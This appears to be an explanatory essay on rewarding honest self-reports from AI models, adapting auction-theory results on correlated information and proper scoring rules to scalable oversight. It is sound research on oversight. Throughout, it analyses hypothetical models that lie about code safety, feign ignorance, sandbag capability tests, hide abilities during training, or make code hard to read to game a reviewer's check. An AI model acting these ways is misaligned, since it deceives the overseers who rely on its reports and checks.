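# When an overseer's evidence is too weakly correlated to reward honest reports

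## The reporter, the check and the reward

People who train and supervise AI models increasingly rely on the models' reports about their own work, which they often cannot verify directly. One remedy is to encourage honesty by giving the model a higher reward when its report fits other evidence. Whether this can work depends on how closely that evidence is correlated with what the model knows. Economists worked out the mathematics in the 1980s for auctions, where a seller wants to learn what bidders would be willing to pay, and some now apply it to AI.

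The problem belongs to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise models on tasks that their supervisors cannot fully evaluate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions: using a limited amount of human oversight effectively in training (Amodei et al., 2016), and supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires (Bowman et al., 2022). The paper reports progress in limited scenarios, but no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

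Suppose a model has written some code and knows whether it is safe to run. The model reports "safe" or "faulty". A human reviewer then reads the code and passes or fails it. She passes 90% of safe code, but also 60% of faulty code. (These figures are illustrative.) The overseer, who sets the model's reward, sees only the report and the verdict.

The model's *knowledge state*, which economists call its type, is what it privately knows or believes about the question. The *check* is any evidence besides the report, such as the reviewer's verdict, on which the overseer can base the reward. The *check table* has a row for each knowledge state and a column for each result of the check, and each entry is the probability of that result given that state.

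| Knowledge state | Reviewer passes | Reviewer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Code is safe | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Code is faulty | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Suppose also that code reported as safe goes straight to users, and that their ratings, which the overseer does not control, are worth one point to the model. The model then has a *temptation* of one point to call faulty code safe. A temptation is what the model gains from a particular false report, apart from the reward the overseer controls.

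The overseer can respond by offering the model a bet. A report of "faulty" earns nothing, whatever the verdict. A report of "safe" earns 0.4 points if the reviewer passes the code and loses 3.6 points if she fails it. The model's *expected reward* is the sum of each possible reward multiplied by its probability in the model's row. For safe code the bet is worth 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 3.6 = 0, so an honest model loses nothing on average by accepting it. For faulty code it is worth 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 3.6 = −1.2, which outweighs the point from the users, so a model that maximises its expected total will admit the fault.

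The reviewer still misses six faults in ten, but the overseer now gets an accurate report every time because the model has to bet on her verdict, which it can predict better than the overseer can. This works only because the two rows differ. If she passed safe and faulty code equally often, a lie would have the same expected reward as the truth, whatever numbers were chosen.

### Where the idea comes from

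The economist Roger Myerson described a bet of this kind in *Optimal Auction Design* (1981). Two bidders each value an object at either 10 or 100, and each thinks there is a two-in-three chance that the other has the same value. The seller would like to charge a bidder who values the object at 100 the full amount, but that bidder can claim to value it at 10. There is a one-in-three chance that the other bidder's value is 10, in which case a coin toss decides who gets the object. If the lying bidder wins, they pay 10 instead of 100, so the lie gains them 15 on average.

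Myerson's seller therefore makes anyone who claims a value of 10 accept a side-bet, in which the bidder pays 30 if the other bidder's value is 100 and receives 15 if it is 10. The bet is worth zero on average to an honest bidder, but −15 to one whose value is really 100, because he thinks the other bidder's value is probably 100 too. That loss exactly offsets what he would gain by lying. The seller earns 70 on average, which is the full value of the object to whoever wants it most. If the seller may never pay money out, he can earn at most 66⅔ on average.

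Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean turned this sort of example into a general theory. *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (1985) gave sufficient conditions for a seller to capture the full surplus, meaning everything the buyers would otherwise have gained from the trade. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988) identified exactly when a seller can use what bidders know about each other to earn as much as if he knew every bidder's willingness to pay. Like Myerson's, their auctions depend on lotteries with the right properties.

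In the AI case, the overseer takes the place of the seller and the model takes the place of a bidder. The bidder's valuation becomes the knowledge state, and the other bidders' information becomes the check. The closest match in the auction literature is *Maximizing Revenue with Limited Correlation* (Albert, Conitzer and Lopomo, 2016), which studies a seller who faces a single buyer and can make the price depend on an outside signal that both observe afterwards, such as how often people click on a search advertisement that the buyer has bid for.

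Economists have never been quite comfortable with the result, which suggests that private information is often worth nothing to the person who holds it. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, call that prediction unrealistic and list reasons why full extraction may fail, including risk aversion, collusion, tight budgets and limits on how much a bidder can lose. Some of these look less serious when the bidder is a model. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, point out that raising a model's reward need not cost any money, and they treat rewards as unbounded. The number recorded as the reward can indeed be set as high as one likes, but a reward ten times as large may not influence a trained model ten times as much.

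### Honesty, truth and the model's own expectations

A report is honest if it states what the model believes, even if that belief is false. A model that overlooks a bug and reports "safe" is honest but wrong. If the model believes the code is faulty but reports "safe", its report is dishonest even if the code happens to be safe. Rewards of the kind described above affect whether the model reports honestly, since it has only its own beliefs to go on when it chooses a report.

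A reporter can be uncertain even about a question with a settled answer, such as whether a program has a bug. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) notes in a footnote that once a model has written down an answer, the objective probability that it is correct is either 0 or 1, but a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain which.

The relevant rows of the check table are therefore the model's own expectations about the check. Albert and colleagues define each row as the bidder's belief about the outside signal. An overseer who has carefully measured the reviewer's record may still have the wrong table if the model has a different idea of the reviewer. In the code example, reporting "safe" has the higher expected reward whenever the model thinks the reviewer is more than 65% likely to pass the code. The reviewer actually passes faulty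 code 60% of the time, but a model that expects her to pass it 70% of the time will lie.

Raising the stakes replaces one problem with another. If the overseer multiplies both sides of the bet by ten, the threshold rises to 0.875, and the careless-reviewer mistake no longer matters. But a model that knows the code is safe and slightly underrates the reviewer, expecting her to pass it 85% of the time, will then report "faulty" to avoid the bet.

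How much this matters depends partly on the degree of uncertainty. Albert and colleagues cite their earlier finding that even slight uncertainty about a bidder's beliefs can leave the best scheme no better than a take-it-or-leave-it price. Lopomo and colleagues prove that full extraction survives if the uncertainty is small enough and fails if it is large. For AI, Bergemann and colleagues let the model and the designer disagree about how likely each state of the world is, as long as they agree on which states are possible. But in their scheme for scoring models against one another, the designer knows what each type of model expects of the others, and nobody can simply look that up for a real model.

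Beliefs also come in degrees. A model that gives the code only a 20% chance of being safe expects a pass with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66. This is just over the threshold, so the model reports "safe" under the original bet. Because there are only two possible reports, this model, which is fairly sure the code has a fault, gives the same report as one that is sure there is none. An overseer who wants to know how sure the model is needs a reward for reported probabilities.

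### The quadratic scoring rule

A proper scoring rule is a payment rule under which reporting one's actual probabilities gives the highest expected score. If every other report does strictly worse, the rule is strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that the forecaster "is encouraged to quote her true belief".

The best-known example is the quadratic rule, or Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the forecaster reports a probability *q* of yes, and the outcome *a* is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The forecaster's penalty is (*q* − *a*)².

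Suppose a model believes that a program will pass its tests with probability 0.7. If it reports 0.7, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it reports 0.9, the expected penalty rises to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, and if it reports 1, to 0.30. In general, a model that believes *p* and reports *q* has an expected penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term comes from the model's uncertainty and doesn't depend on the report. The second is the squared gap between report and belief, which is zero only when the model reports what it believes.

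The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between *q* and *a*, the same model would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1, so it would always claim certainty.

The rule comes from weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. McCarthy first stated the general property clearly in 1956.

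To use such a rule with a check, the overseer treats a reported knowledge state as a forecast of the check's result. "Safe" becomes a forecast that the reviewer will pass the code with probability 0.9, and "faulty" a forecast of 0.6. A model that knows the code is faulty and says "safe" raises its expected penalty by (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. That is far too little to offset a one-point gain from lying, but if the overseer multiplies the score by 12, lying raises the expected penalty by 1.08, which exceeds the gain. Bergemann and colleagues build their peer-scoring scheme this way and describe it as a benchmark in the spirit of Crémer and McLean.

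A scoring rule on its own doesn't account for other incentives to misreport. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) points out that a probability report is rewarded twice, once by the score and once by the decision it triggers. Suppose the overseer approves any program with a reported probability of at least 0.7, and approval is worth 0.04 to the model. A model with a belief of 0.6 will report 0.7, since the exaggeration lowers its expected score by only 0.01.

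Lovén and Tarkoma show that the overseer can still make the right decisions by setting the bar for approval where the penalty for exaggerating equals the value of approval to the marginal model. Here the bar is a report of 0.9. A model with a belief of 0.7 would incur a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04 by reporting 0.9, which is exactly what approval is worth to it. A model with a lower belief would lose more than it gained. Models with beliefs between 0.7 and 0.9 therefore exaggerate, but the overseer approves the same programs she would have approved had she seen the models' beliefs.

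### What a reward means for a model

A bidder wants money, but what it means for a trained model to "respond to rewards" is less obvious. Bergemann and colleagues offer two readings. On the literal reading, the model's preferences are the rewards that shaped it, though pretraining and later adjustments leave those preferences opaque. On the as-if reading, talk of preferences is shorthand for coherent behaviour. If the model's choices are stable enough, one can describe them *as if* they maximised some quantity, whatever happens inside the model. The arithmetic is the same on both readings, and it predicts what a model will do only as far as training has brought the model's choices into line with expected reward.

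Experiments with the quadratic rule show that training can bring a model's stated confidence close to its accuracy. Damani and colleagues trained a language model to give an answer together with a confidence, and rewarded it with one point for a correct answer minus the quadratic penalty on the confidence. On questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the experimenters had removed, it answered 62.1% correctly, against 63.0% for a model rewarded for correctness alone. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.03 for the first model and 0.37 for the second.

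Under the quadratic penalty alone, a model that honestly reports a confidence of *p* expects to lose *p*(1 − *p*). This loss is zero when *p* is 1 but also when *p* is 0, so a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Adding a point for a correct answer rules this out. The expected total becomes *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which is highest for the answer most likely to be correct.

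*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tests the reward without the extra point for correctness. A small model trained on the quadratic penalty alone got none of the medium-difficulty questions right, but its score was almost perfect because it stated a confidence close to zero, which was in a sense entirely honest. The same model trained with the extra point got 63% of those questions right.

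A payment leaves a bidder's tastes unchanged, but a reward in training changes the model that receives it. The UK AI Security Institute points out in its research agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, that most economic models hold the reporter's utility function fixed, whereas developers can modify an AI's in response to what it has done. A model aware that it is in training may want to avoid being modified, which would give it a further temptation to misreport. The overseer has no obvious way to measure this temptation, and the rewards in the code example don't account for it.

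## Which checks can make honesty pay

If two rows of the check table are identical, no reward based on the check can make the model prefer to report truthfully which of the two states it is in. If all the rows differ, a large enough reward makes honesty the model's best choice in every state. Two stricter conditions, convex independence and full row rank, also let the overseer set how much reward an honest model gets in each state.

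Suppose an overseer asks a model whether a software patch fixes a bug, then runs a test that passes 90% of working patches and 10% of those that don't work. The model may know that the patch works, know that it doesn't, or not know. If it doesn't know, it considers the two possibilities equally likely, so it expects a pass with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

| Knowledge state | Test passes | Test fails |
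|---|---|---|
| Knows yes | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Knows no | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Does not know | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### Identical rows

Suppose two knowledge states, X and Y, have the same row, so any given report has the same expected reward in both. Let *A* be the expected reward for reporting X and *B* the expected reward for reporting Y. Let *g* be the model's temptation to report Y when it is in X, and *h* its temptation to report X when it is in Y. Honesty requires *A* ≥ *B* + *g* in state X and *B* ≥ *A* + *h* in state Y. Adding the two inequalities gives *g* + *h* ≤ 0, and the overseer controls neither *g* nor *h*.

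In the code example, suppose the reviewer passes safe and faulty code equally often. A model with faulty code gains a point from the users' ratings by calling it safe, so its temptation to lie is 1. A model with safe code would lose that point by calling it faulty, so its temptation is −1, and the two sum to zero. The overseer can then award a flat point for the report "faulty". Both reports now earn the same whether the code is safe or faulty, so the model has no incentive to lie or to tell the truth.

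The sum can also be negative. If users rate faulty code lower, so that releasing it is worth only 0.4 points to the model, the temptations are 0.4 and −1. Any flat reward between 0.4 and 1 for "faulty" makes honesty strictly better in both states. This works without the reviewer because the users' ratings depend on whether the code is safe, so the users are in effect doing the checking. If the model gains from misleading the overseer in both directions, the sum is positive and no reward will work.

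Bergemann and colleagues generalise this test, building on a 1987 result by Jean-Charles Rochet. Their version uses loops of knowledge states, where the model in each state pretends to be in the next. If the reward can't depend on the state of the world, honesty is achievable only when the temptations around every such loop sum to zero or less.

Rows sometimes match only because the check is coarse. A model that knows the patch works about half the time and a model that has no idea whether it works will both assign probability 0.5 to a pass. If the overseer runs the test twice, their predictions differ. The first model assigns probability 0.25 to two passes. The second thinks the patch either works or doesn't, so it assigns them probability 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41.

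### Distinct rows

The quadratic score extends to checks with any number of results. Let *q* be the row that belongs to the reported state. When the check gives result *k*, the overseer pays

*L* × (2*q*ₖ − Σ*q*ⱼ²),

where *L* is a multiplier and the sum runs over all the results. If the row of the model's true state is *p*, the expected payment is *L* × (2Σ*p*ⱼ*q*ⱼ − Σ*q*ⱼ²), which equals

*L* × (Σ*p*ⱼ² − Σ(*p*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ)²).

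As with a yes-or-no question, only the second sum depends on the report. It is the squared distance between the two rows, so the model loses *L* times that squared distance if it lies.

With a finite number of states, the squared distance between rows has a minimum, δ, and the temptation has a maximum, *M*. If the rows are all distinct, δ is above zero, and any *L* greater than *M*/δ makes honesty strictly better than every lie. Bergemann and colleagues use this proof for their peer-scoring scheme, but it works for any check.

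In the patch example, the squared distance between "does not know" and either confident state is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, and between the two confident states it is 1.28. (For a pass/fail check, this is always twice the squared gap in pass rates.) To outweigh a one-point gain from misreporting, *L* must therefore exceed 3.125. With *L* = 4, the report "yes" earns 3.92 if the test passes and loses 2.48 if it fails, while "don't know" earns 2 either way. A model that does not know but says "yes" scores 0.72 on average instead of 2, so it loses 1.28 to gain one point.

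So an overseer who wants only honest reports, and can make the reward as large as she likes, needs only distinct rows. This holds for models whose aims stay fixed and that expect to be checked. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contrasts this with training a model so that later users can ask it a question and expect an honest answer with no reward at stake. Whether a model rewarded for honesty under a check would also be honest without one is a separate question.

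### How much honest ignorance can earn

With *L* = 4, an honest model receives a reward of 3.28 on average when it knows the answer and 2 when it doesn't. This test does not allow the overseer to reward honesty equally in all three states if the model gains anything by feigning ignorance.

The row for "does not know" is the average of the other two. So whatever the overseer pays for the report "don't know", an ignorant model's expected earnings from it are the average of what a model that knows yes and a model that knows no would expect to earn from it. If that average is higher than the average of what the two confident models expect to earn honestly, at least one of them would earn more by feigning ignorance. For honesty to pay for all three, an ignorant model can therefore earn at most the average of the two confident models' honest earnings. If feigning ignorance also saves a model work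 worth one point, this limit drops by one point.

A side bet doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model that answers "don't know" also loses a point if the test passes and gains a point if it fails. On average, an ignorant model gains nothing from this bet and a model that knows the answer is yes loses 0.8 points, which is what the overseer wants. But a model that knows the answer is no gains 0.8 points. Reversing the bet would make the model that knows yes gain and the model that knows no lose. Danau and Vinella (2018), in *On the Optimal Use of Correlated Information in Contractual Design*, describe the same conflict for a buyer who doesn't know a supplier's costs. Intermediate costs are hard to deal with because suppliers with higher and with lower costs may both want to report them.

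If the result of a check depends only on whether the patch works, a model that doesn't know whether it works must expect an average of the two cases, which is why the ignorant row lies between the others. Making the tests more accurate or running more of them doesn't change this. After two runs, the probabilities of two passes, one pass and no passes are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01 for a working patch, and 0.01, 0.18 and 0.81 for one that doesn't work. For the ignorant model they are 0.41, 0.18 and 0.41, the exact average.

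Albert and colleagues give a general version of the limit. In their auction, a seller can take the whole surplus from a buyer who is honest on average if and only if some convex function passes through the required payoffs, plotted against the buyer's beliefs. A convex function never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. For a pass/fail check, one can plot the honest model's expected reward against the pass rate. The curve can sag in the middle but can't bulge upwards. The ordinary quadratic score has this shape too, since an honest model's expected penalty is largest when it is completely unsure.

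Sellers care about such limits because they lose whatever money the buyer keeps. An overseer cares because a model that investigates before it reports has some control over the knowledge state it ends up in. If honest bad news earns less than honest good news, the model does better by not looking for bad news, which it can do without lying. If honest bad news earns more, a model that can cause trouble gains by causing it and then reporting it truthfully. Equal expected rewards in every state remove both incentives.

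The case for rewarding admissions of ignorance equally is less clear, because a lower reward gives the model a reason to find out. But when nobody could have found out, a lower reward only gives the model a reason to avoid the question.

### Convex independence

To reward ignorance more, the overseer needs a check whose results vary with the model's ignorance as well as with whether the patch works. Suppose she replaces the test with a human expert, who may say that the patch works, that it fails, or that he can't tell. The patches the model can't judge tend to be difficult, and the expert struggles with them too.

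| Knowledge state | "Works" | "Fails" | "Can't tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows yes | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Knows no | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Does not know | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.3 |

The average of the two confident rows is now (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), which differs from the ignorant row. No row is a weighted average of the others, so the table satisfies convex independence.

The overseer can now build a side bet for the report "don't know". The bet should treat the two confident states alike, so the model loses one point if the expert says either "works" or "fails". An ignorant model expects one of those verdicts with probability 0.7. For the bet to be worth zero to that model, it has to gain 0.7/0.3 = 7/3 points when the expert says "can't tell". The bet is then (−1, −1, 7/3). A model that knows the answer expects −0.9 + 0.1 × 7/3 = −2/3 from it, whichever answer it knows. The overseer can multiply the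 bet by any number, and it will still be worth zero to an ignorant model. Multiplied by three, the bet becomes (−3, −3, 7), and a confident model loses two points on average.

The reports "yes" and "no" can have side bets too. Each bet might win one point if the expert's verdict matches the report ("works" for "yes", "fails" for "no") and lose four otherwise.

| Knowledge state | Reports "yes" | Reports "no" | Reports "don't know" |
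|---|---|---|---|
| Knows yes | 0 | −3.5 | −2 |
| Knows no | −3.5 | 0 | −2 |
| Does not know | −2.25 | −2.25 | 0 |

In each state, an honest report has an expected reward of zero, and every lie loses at least two points on average. If the overseer adds the same fixed reward to all three reports, an honest model expects that amount whatever it knows, and an outside benefit of less than two points is not enough to make it lie.

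Such bets exist whenever convex independence holds. *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon, 2021) sets out the standard proof, which treats each row as a point in space with one coordinate per check result. The weighted averages of the other rows fill a convex region, and the honest row lies outside it. The separating hyperplane theorem then guarantees that a flat surface can pass between the point and the region. This means there is a list of payments, one for each check result, whose expected value is higher in the honest state than in any other. Subtracting the honest state's expected value from every payment lowers the expected value by the same amount in all states, because the probabilities in each row add up to one. The resulting payments are the side bet, with an expected value of zero in the honest state and below zero in every other state.

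The reward for each report is then a flat amount plus a multiple of its side bet. Suppose the flat amount is *a* for the false report and *b* for the true one, the temptation is *g*, and the liar loses *d* on average on the false report's side bet. Lying brings no net gain once the multiple is at least (*a* − *b* + *g*)/*d*. With finitely many states, some multiple is large enough for every lie. The overseer can therefore set the flat amounts however she likes, then choose a multiple that offsets the temptations.

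Crémer and McLean proved in 1988 that a seller can take the full surplus if and only if this condition holds. Their result requires honesty to be best for each bidder only on average, given what that bidder expects of the others. Obara (2003), in *The Full Surplus Extraction Theorem with Hidden Actions*, notes that they proved it for bidders who know their own valuations, but that it extends easily to cases where one bidder's valuation depends on what another knows.

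*Optimal contracts with public ex post information* (Riordan and Sappington, 1988) studies the case closest to an overseer with a check. A buyer doesn't know a seller's costs but later sees a public signal related to them, such as an audit result. As Danau and Vinella describe it, the contract gives each type of seller a reward for one value of the signal and the same punishment for every other value. All three bets in the patch example have this form.

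Riordan and Sappington found that the buyer can do as well as if she knew the costs when the signal has at least as many dimensions as the costs. A less detailed signal is also enough if one of its values becomes more likely as costs rise, and the probability of that value is a more concave function of the seller's type than the cost function is. The equivalent for the pass/fail test would be a model with its own reason not to feign ignorance. If admitting ignorance lowers the model's user ratings by a point, the limit on the reward for honest ignorance rises by a point, just enough to make up for the loss.

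### Full row rank

Under full row rank, the overseer can also set the expected payment in every state with a single list of payments that does not depend on the report. Each state gives one linear equation, in which the payments, weighted by the probabilities in that state's row, must add up to the target expected payment. Because no row is a linear combination of the others, these equations have a solution for any set of targets.

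The expert's table has full row rank, so the overseer can choose rewards that add an average of one point in the ignorant state and nothing in the confident ones. With rewards of (−0.5, −0.5, 4.5), the model's expected reward is −0.45 + 0.45 = 0 in a confident state and −0.35 + 1.35 = 1 in the ignorant state. The model receives these rewards whatever it reports, so they can't affect which report is best.

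This gives the overseer a second way to equalise rewards. With the expert as the check, the quadratic score at *L* = 4 gives an honest model an expected reward of 2.64 when it is confident and 1.34 when it is ignorant. If she adds 1.3 times the payments above, the expected reward is 2.64 in all three states. She can't do this with the pass/fail test, because any payments with an expected value of zero in both confident states also have an expected value of zero in the ignorant state.

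Crémer and McLean relied on full row rank in their 1985 paper, where a monopolist sells to buyers whose valuations may depend on one another's information. They wanted honesty to hold *ex post*, meaning no buyer would regret an honest report even after learning the others' reports. As Albert and colleagues explain, the construction starts with an auction in which honest bidding is already best and adds a lottery on the outside information. Their own theorem shows that ex post honesty is so demanding because the seller can use only one lottery for all buyers, so the payoffs must fit a straight line or a flat surface instead of a convex curve.

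An overseer usually can't achieve ex post honesty, where honesty is still the model's best choice after the expert's verdict is known. Once the expert has given his verdict, the model's private knowledge no longer affects what it expects him to say. The two honesty constraints for any pair of states are then the same as if the rows were identical, so the temptations must again sum to zero or less. If they sum to more than zero, the overseer can at most make honesty the model's best choice before the verdict is known.

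Full row rank implies convex independence, because a weighted average is a kind of linear combination, and convex independence implies distinct rows. A pass/fail check can satisfy convex independence for at most two knowledge states, because its rows all lie on a line, and of any three rows on a line, one lies between the other two or coincides with one of them. With three possible results, the rows lie in a plane, so any number of states can be convexly independent, as points on a circle are, but full row rank is possible for at most three.

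Albert and colleagues measured the difference in simulations with 30 buyer types and a correlation of 0.1 between the buyer's type and the outside signal. When buyers had to be honest only on average, ten signal values were enough to make the seller's revenue indistinguishable from the full surplus. The ex post schemes earned markedly less until there were as many signal values as types.

### Lies the model cannot tell

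We have assumed so far that the model can make any report in any state, but often it can't. A model can pretend not to know how to solve a problem, but it can't produce a solution it can't find. Economists call this partial verification, and Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont analysed it in 1986. Bergemann and colleagues apply it to AI through a *verification order*, which lists the types that each type can imitate. In their framework, an agent can withhold evidence of a capability but cannot fake it.

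Each lie the model can't tell removes a constraint, so a scheme can work even when two rows are identical. The argument about identical rows combined two temptations, one for each direction of lying. If only one of the two lies is possible, a flat bonus for the other report is enough to deter it. Suppose the overseer accepts "yes" or "no" about the patch only with a proof that she can verify. An ignorant model can't supply one, so the only lie left is to feign ignorance. She can prevent that by paying more for a proof than for "don't know", as long as the difference exceeds what the model gains by feigning ignorance.

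Demanding proof still doesn't let the overseer reward ignorance as much as knowledge if her only other check is the pass/fail test, because it doesn't stop confident models from feigning ignorance.

Bergemann and colleagues study a similar case, in which a model may sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a capability test. The designer can't offer rewards and can only cap what the model is allowed to do, based on its score. A capable model can always choose a low score, so the cap must never fall as the score rises. If more capable models are better aligned, the designer does as well as if she knew each model's capability. If more capable models are less well aligned, she would like to give them tighter caps, but they would respond by scoring lower. She can then do no better than set a single cap for all models, which makes the test useless to her.

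The assumption that models can hide capabilities but not fake them is plausible. Bergemann and colleagues cite research in which models concealed abilities even during further training, by avoiding the attempts that would have revealed them. They also cite a technique that can reveal hidden abilities by injecting small amounts of noise into a model. Where it works, it also removes some of the remaining lies.

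### Checks the model can influence

The check table assumes that the model does not influence the check. If the model can influence it, a liar has more rows to choose from. Obara analyses bidders who take a hidden action before they learn their types, and the action can change both what they learn and what they expect of the other bidders. The convex independence condition then becomes stricter. An honest row must not be a weighted average of the other rows, including any that a bidder could reach by taking a different action.

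In the patch example, suppose the model can make its code hard to read, so that the expert is unsure more often. This changes the verdict probabilities from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) if the patch works, and from (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) if it doesn't. A model that knows the patch works can now make the code hard to read, say "don't know" and take the side bet (−3, −3, 7), whose expected value has risen from −2 points to 2.

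The overseer can't fix this by choosing a different bet. The average of the four rows available to a confident model, two clean and two muddied, is exactly (0.35, 0.35, 0.3), the row for honest ignorance. So any bet worth zero to an honestly ignorant model is worth at least zero to some confident model that feigns ignorance, either by muddying the code or by leaving it clean. If feigning ignorance brings any other benefit, the overseer again can't make the rewards equal.

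A model might instead learn the expert's verdict in advance and pick the report with the winning bet. On average, a model that knows the answer is yes would gain 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6 points, and one that doesn't know the answer would gain 2.8. Doubling the bets to deter ordinary lies would also double the value of seeing the verdict early.

Obara's main example has the same structure. Two bidders can each pay to learn more about what an object is worth to them, or pay the same amount to steal the other's information. As the object becomes more valuable, the seller's scheme must make each bidder's payment depend more heavily on the other's report. Stealing then becomes so attractive that the scheme no longer works.

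Obara also shows that when all *n* bidders have the same number of types and *K* possible actions each, full extraction works for almost all information structures only if *K* is at most *n* − 1. With two bidders, giving each a second action is enough to break this. The seller can still get very close to full extraction by having the bidders choose their actions at random, giving every action some chance, and asking them to report both their action and their type. An overseer who copied this would have to let the model tamper with the check occasionally and ask it to report doing so, which would be hard to recommend outside a test environment.

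### Same beliefs, different aims

Two models can have the same beliefs about the patch and the expert, and therefore the same row, even if releasing the patch would further one model's goals and make no difference to the other's. Zvika Neeman showed in 2004 that full extraction fails when two types of bidder share the same beliefs but value the object differently, because the seller can't use bets on the other bidders' information to distinguish them. Economists say that *beliefs determine preferences* when no such pair exists.

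How much this matters to an overseer depends on what she asks. If she asks only about the patch, both models should give the same report, and she can set the side bets to outweigh the larger of the two temptations, provided she knows how large it might be. If she asks whether the model wants the patch released, she is asking it to distinguish two states with identical rows. Unless the model's own interests already favour honesty, the rewards can at best make it indifferent between telling the truth and lying.

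Bergemann and colleagues make the same distinction when they classify what different measurements can do. A reward based only on the state of the world can elicit what a model believes about that state, but not differences in preferences or capabilities. Their scheme for several models gets the models to reveal their aims as well, but it relies on the assumption that any two types differ in what they expect of the other models. Two models with different aims but the same expectations would violate that assumption.

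### Do almost all check tables qualify?

Economists often say that these conditions hold *generically*, which roughly means for almost all tables. This is true when the number of states is fixed and the check has at least as many possible results as there are states. For example, if someone picks the three rows of the expert's table at random, the chance that one is an exact linear combination of the others is zero. Even if one is, a tiny change to the numbers will usually make the rows independent. *The Genericity of the McAfee-Reny Condition for Full Surplus Extraction* (Gizatulina and Hellwig, 2015) describes the tables with full row rank as an open and dense set. This means that small enough changes to such a table leave it in the set, and that every other table has members of the set arbitrarily close to it.

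The check must have enough possible results. If a pass/fail check has three distinct rows, one always lies between the other two, so convex independence fails for every such table.

In 1992, Preston McAfee and Philip Reny extended the theory to infinitely many types. Under the natural analogue of convex independence, a seller can make every buyer's surplus as small as she likes, but she can't always reduce it to zero. Lopomo and colleagues give a counterexample in which full extraction fails even if the seller can offer infinitely many contracts. They also point out that, although she needs only a finite list of contracts to get close to full extraction, a buyer's choice from that list reveals only which group of types he belongs to.

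Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, challenged the claim that full extraction is generically possible. They argued that the claim rests on fixing the number of types in advance, which produces a family of priors that isn't convex. A prior here is a probability distribution over all the bidders' types, and a family is convex if any mixture of two members is also a member. If a convex family contains even one prior with two types that share beliefs but not preferences, full extraction is generically impossible, meaning that it fails for almost all priors in the family. This is because mixing that prior with one that allows full extraction still leaves the pair of types in the population.

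Gizatulina and Hellwig disagree. They prove that almost all functions from types to beliefs satisfy McAfee and Reny's condition, even with infinitely many types. Much of the dispute is about whether to vary the mixture of types in the population, as Heifetz and Neeman do, or the beliefs that go with each type, as Gizatulina and Hellwig do. But Gizatulina and Hellwig warn against concluding that full extraction is likely in practice, since the designer may not know enough to carry it out.

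Neither count helps an overseer much, because nobody picks check tables at random. The ignorant row in the patch example is an exact average because the test result depends only on the patch, and small errors in the measured pass rates would not change that. To find out whether a check qualifies, the overseer has to ask what its results depend on. Even a table that qualifies can have two rows that are arbitrarily close to identical.

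## When the correlation is weak but not zero

Distinct rows, convex independence and full row rank are all yes-or-no conditions. A reviewer who passes 52% of safe code and 50% of faulty code meets all three, as does one who passes 90% and 60%. An overseer can in theory get honest reports with either reviewer, but with the first it needs much larger rewards, more training data and a far more accurate check table.

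The important quantity is the *separation* between two rows, measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. For a pass/fail check, this is the difference between the two pass rates, which is 0.02 for the weak reviewer and 0.3 for the reviewer in the original code example.

### The most that a bounded reward can do

Suppose every reward has to lie between 0 and a maximum *B*, and the overseer wants honesty to beat lying by at least *m* in both of two states, X and Y. Let *p* and *q* be the rows for X and Y. Let *d*ₖ be the reward for reporting X minus the reward for reporting Y when the check gives result *k*. The overseer then needs

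Σ*p*ₖ*d*ₖ ≥ *m* in state X, and −Σ*q*ₖ*d*ₖ ≥ *m* in state Y.

Adding the two gives Σ(*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)*d*ₖ ≥ 2*m*. Each *d*ₖ lies between −*B* and *B*, so the left side can't exceed *B* × Σ|*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|, which is twice *B* times the separation. Therefore

*m* ≤ *B* × separation.

With the weak reviewer, the margin is at most 0.02*B*. If the model can gain a point by lying in either state, *B* must be at least 50. No payment rule can avoid this requirement, because the derivation depends only on the rule's limits.

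One scheme, with a top reward of 51, comes very close to the bound. A report of "safe" earns 49 if the reviewer passes the code and nothing if she fails it, while a report of "faulty" earns 51 if she fails it and nothing if she passes it. When the code is safe, an honest report earns 0.52 × 49 = 25.48 on average and a false one earns 0.48 × 51 = 24.48. When the code is faulty, the averages are 25.5 and 24.5. An honest report therefore earns exactly one point more on average in both cases.

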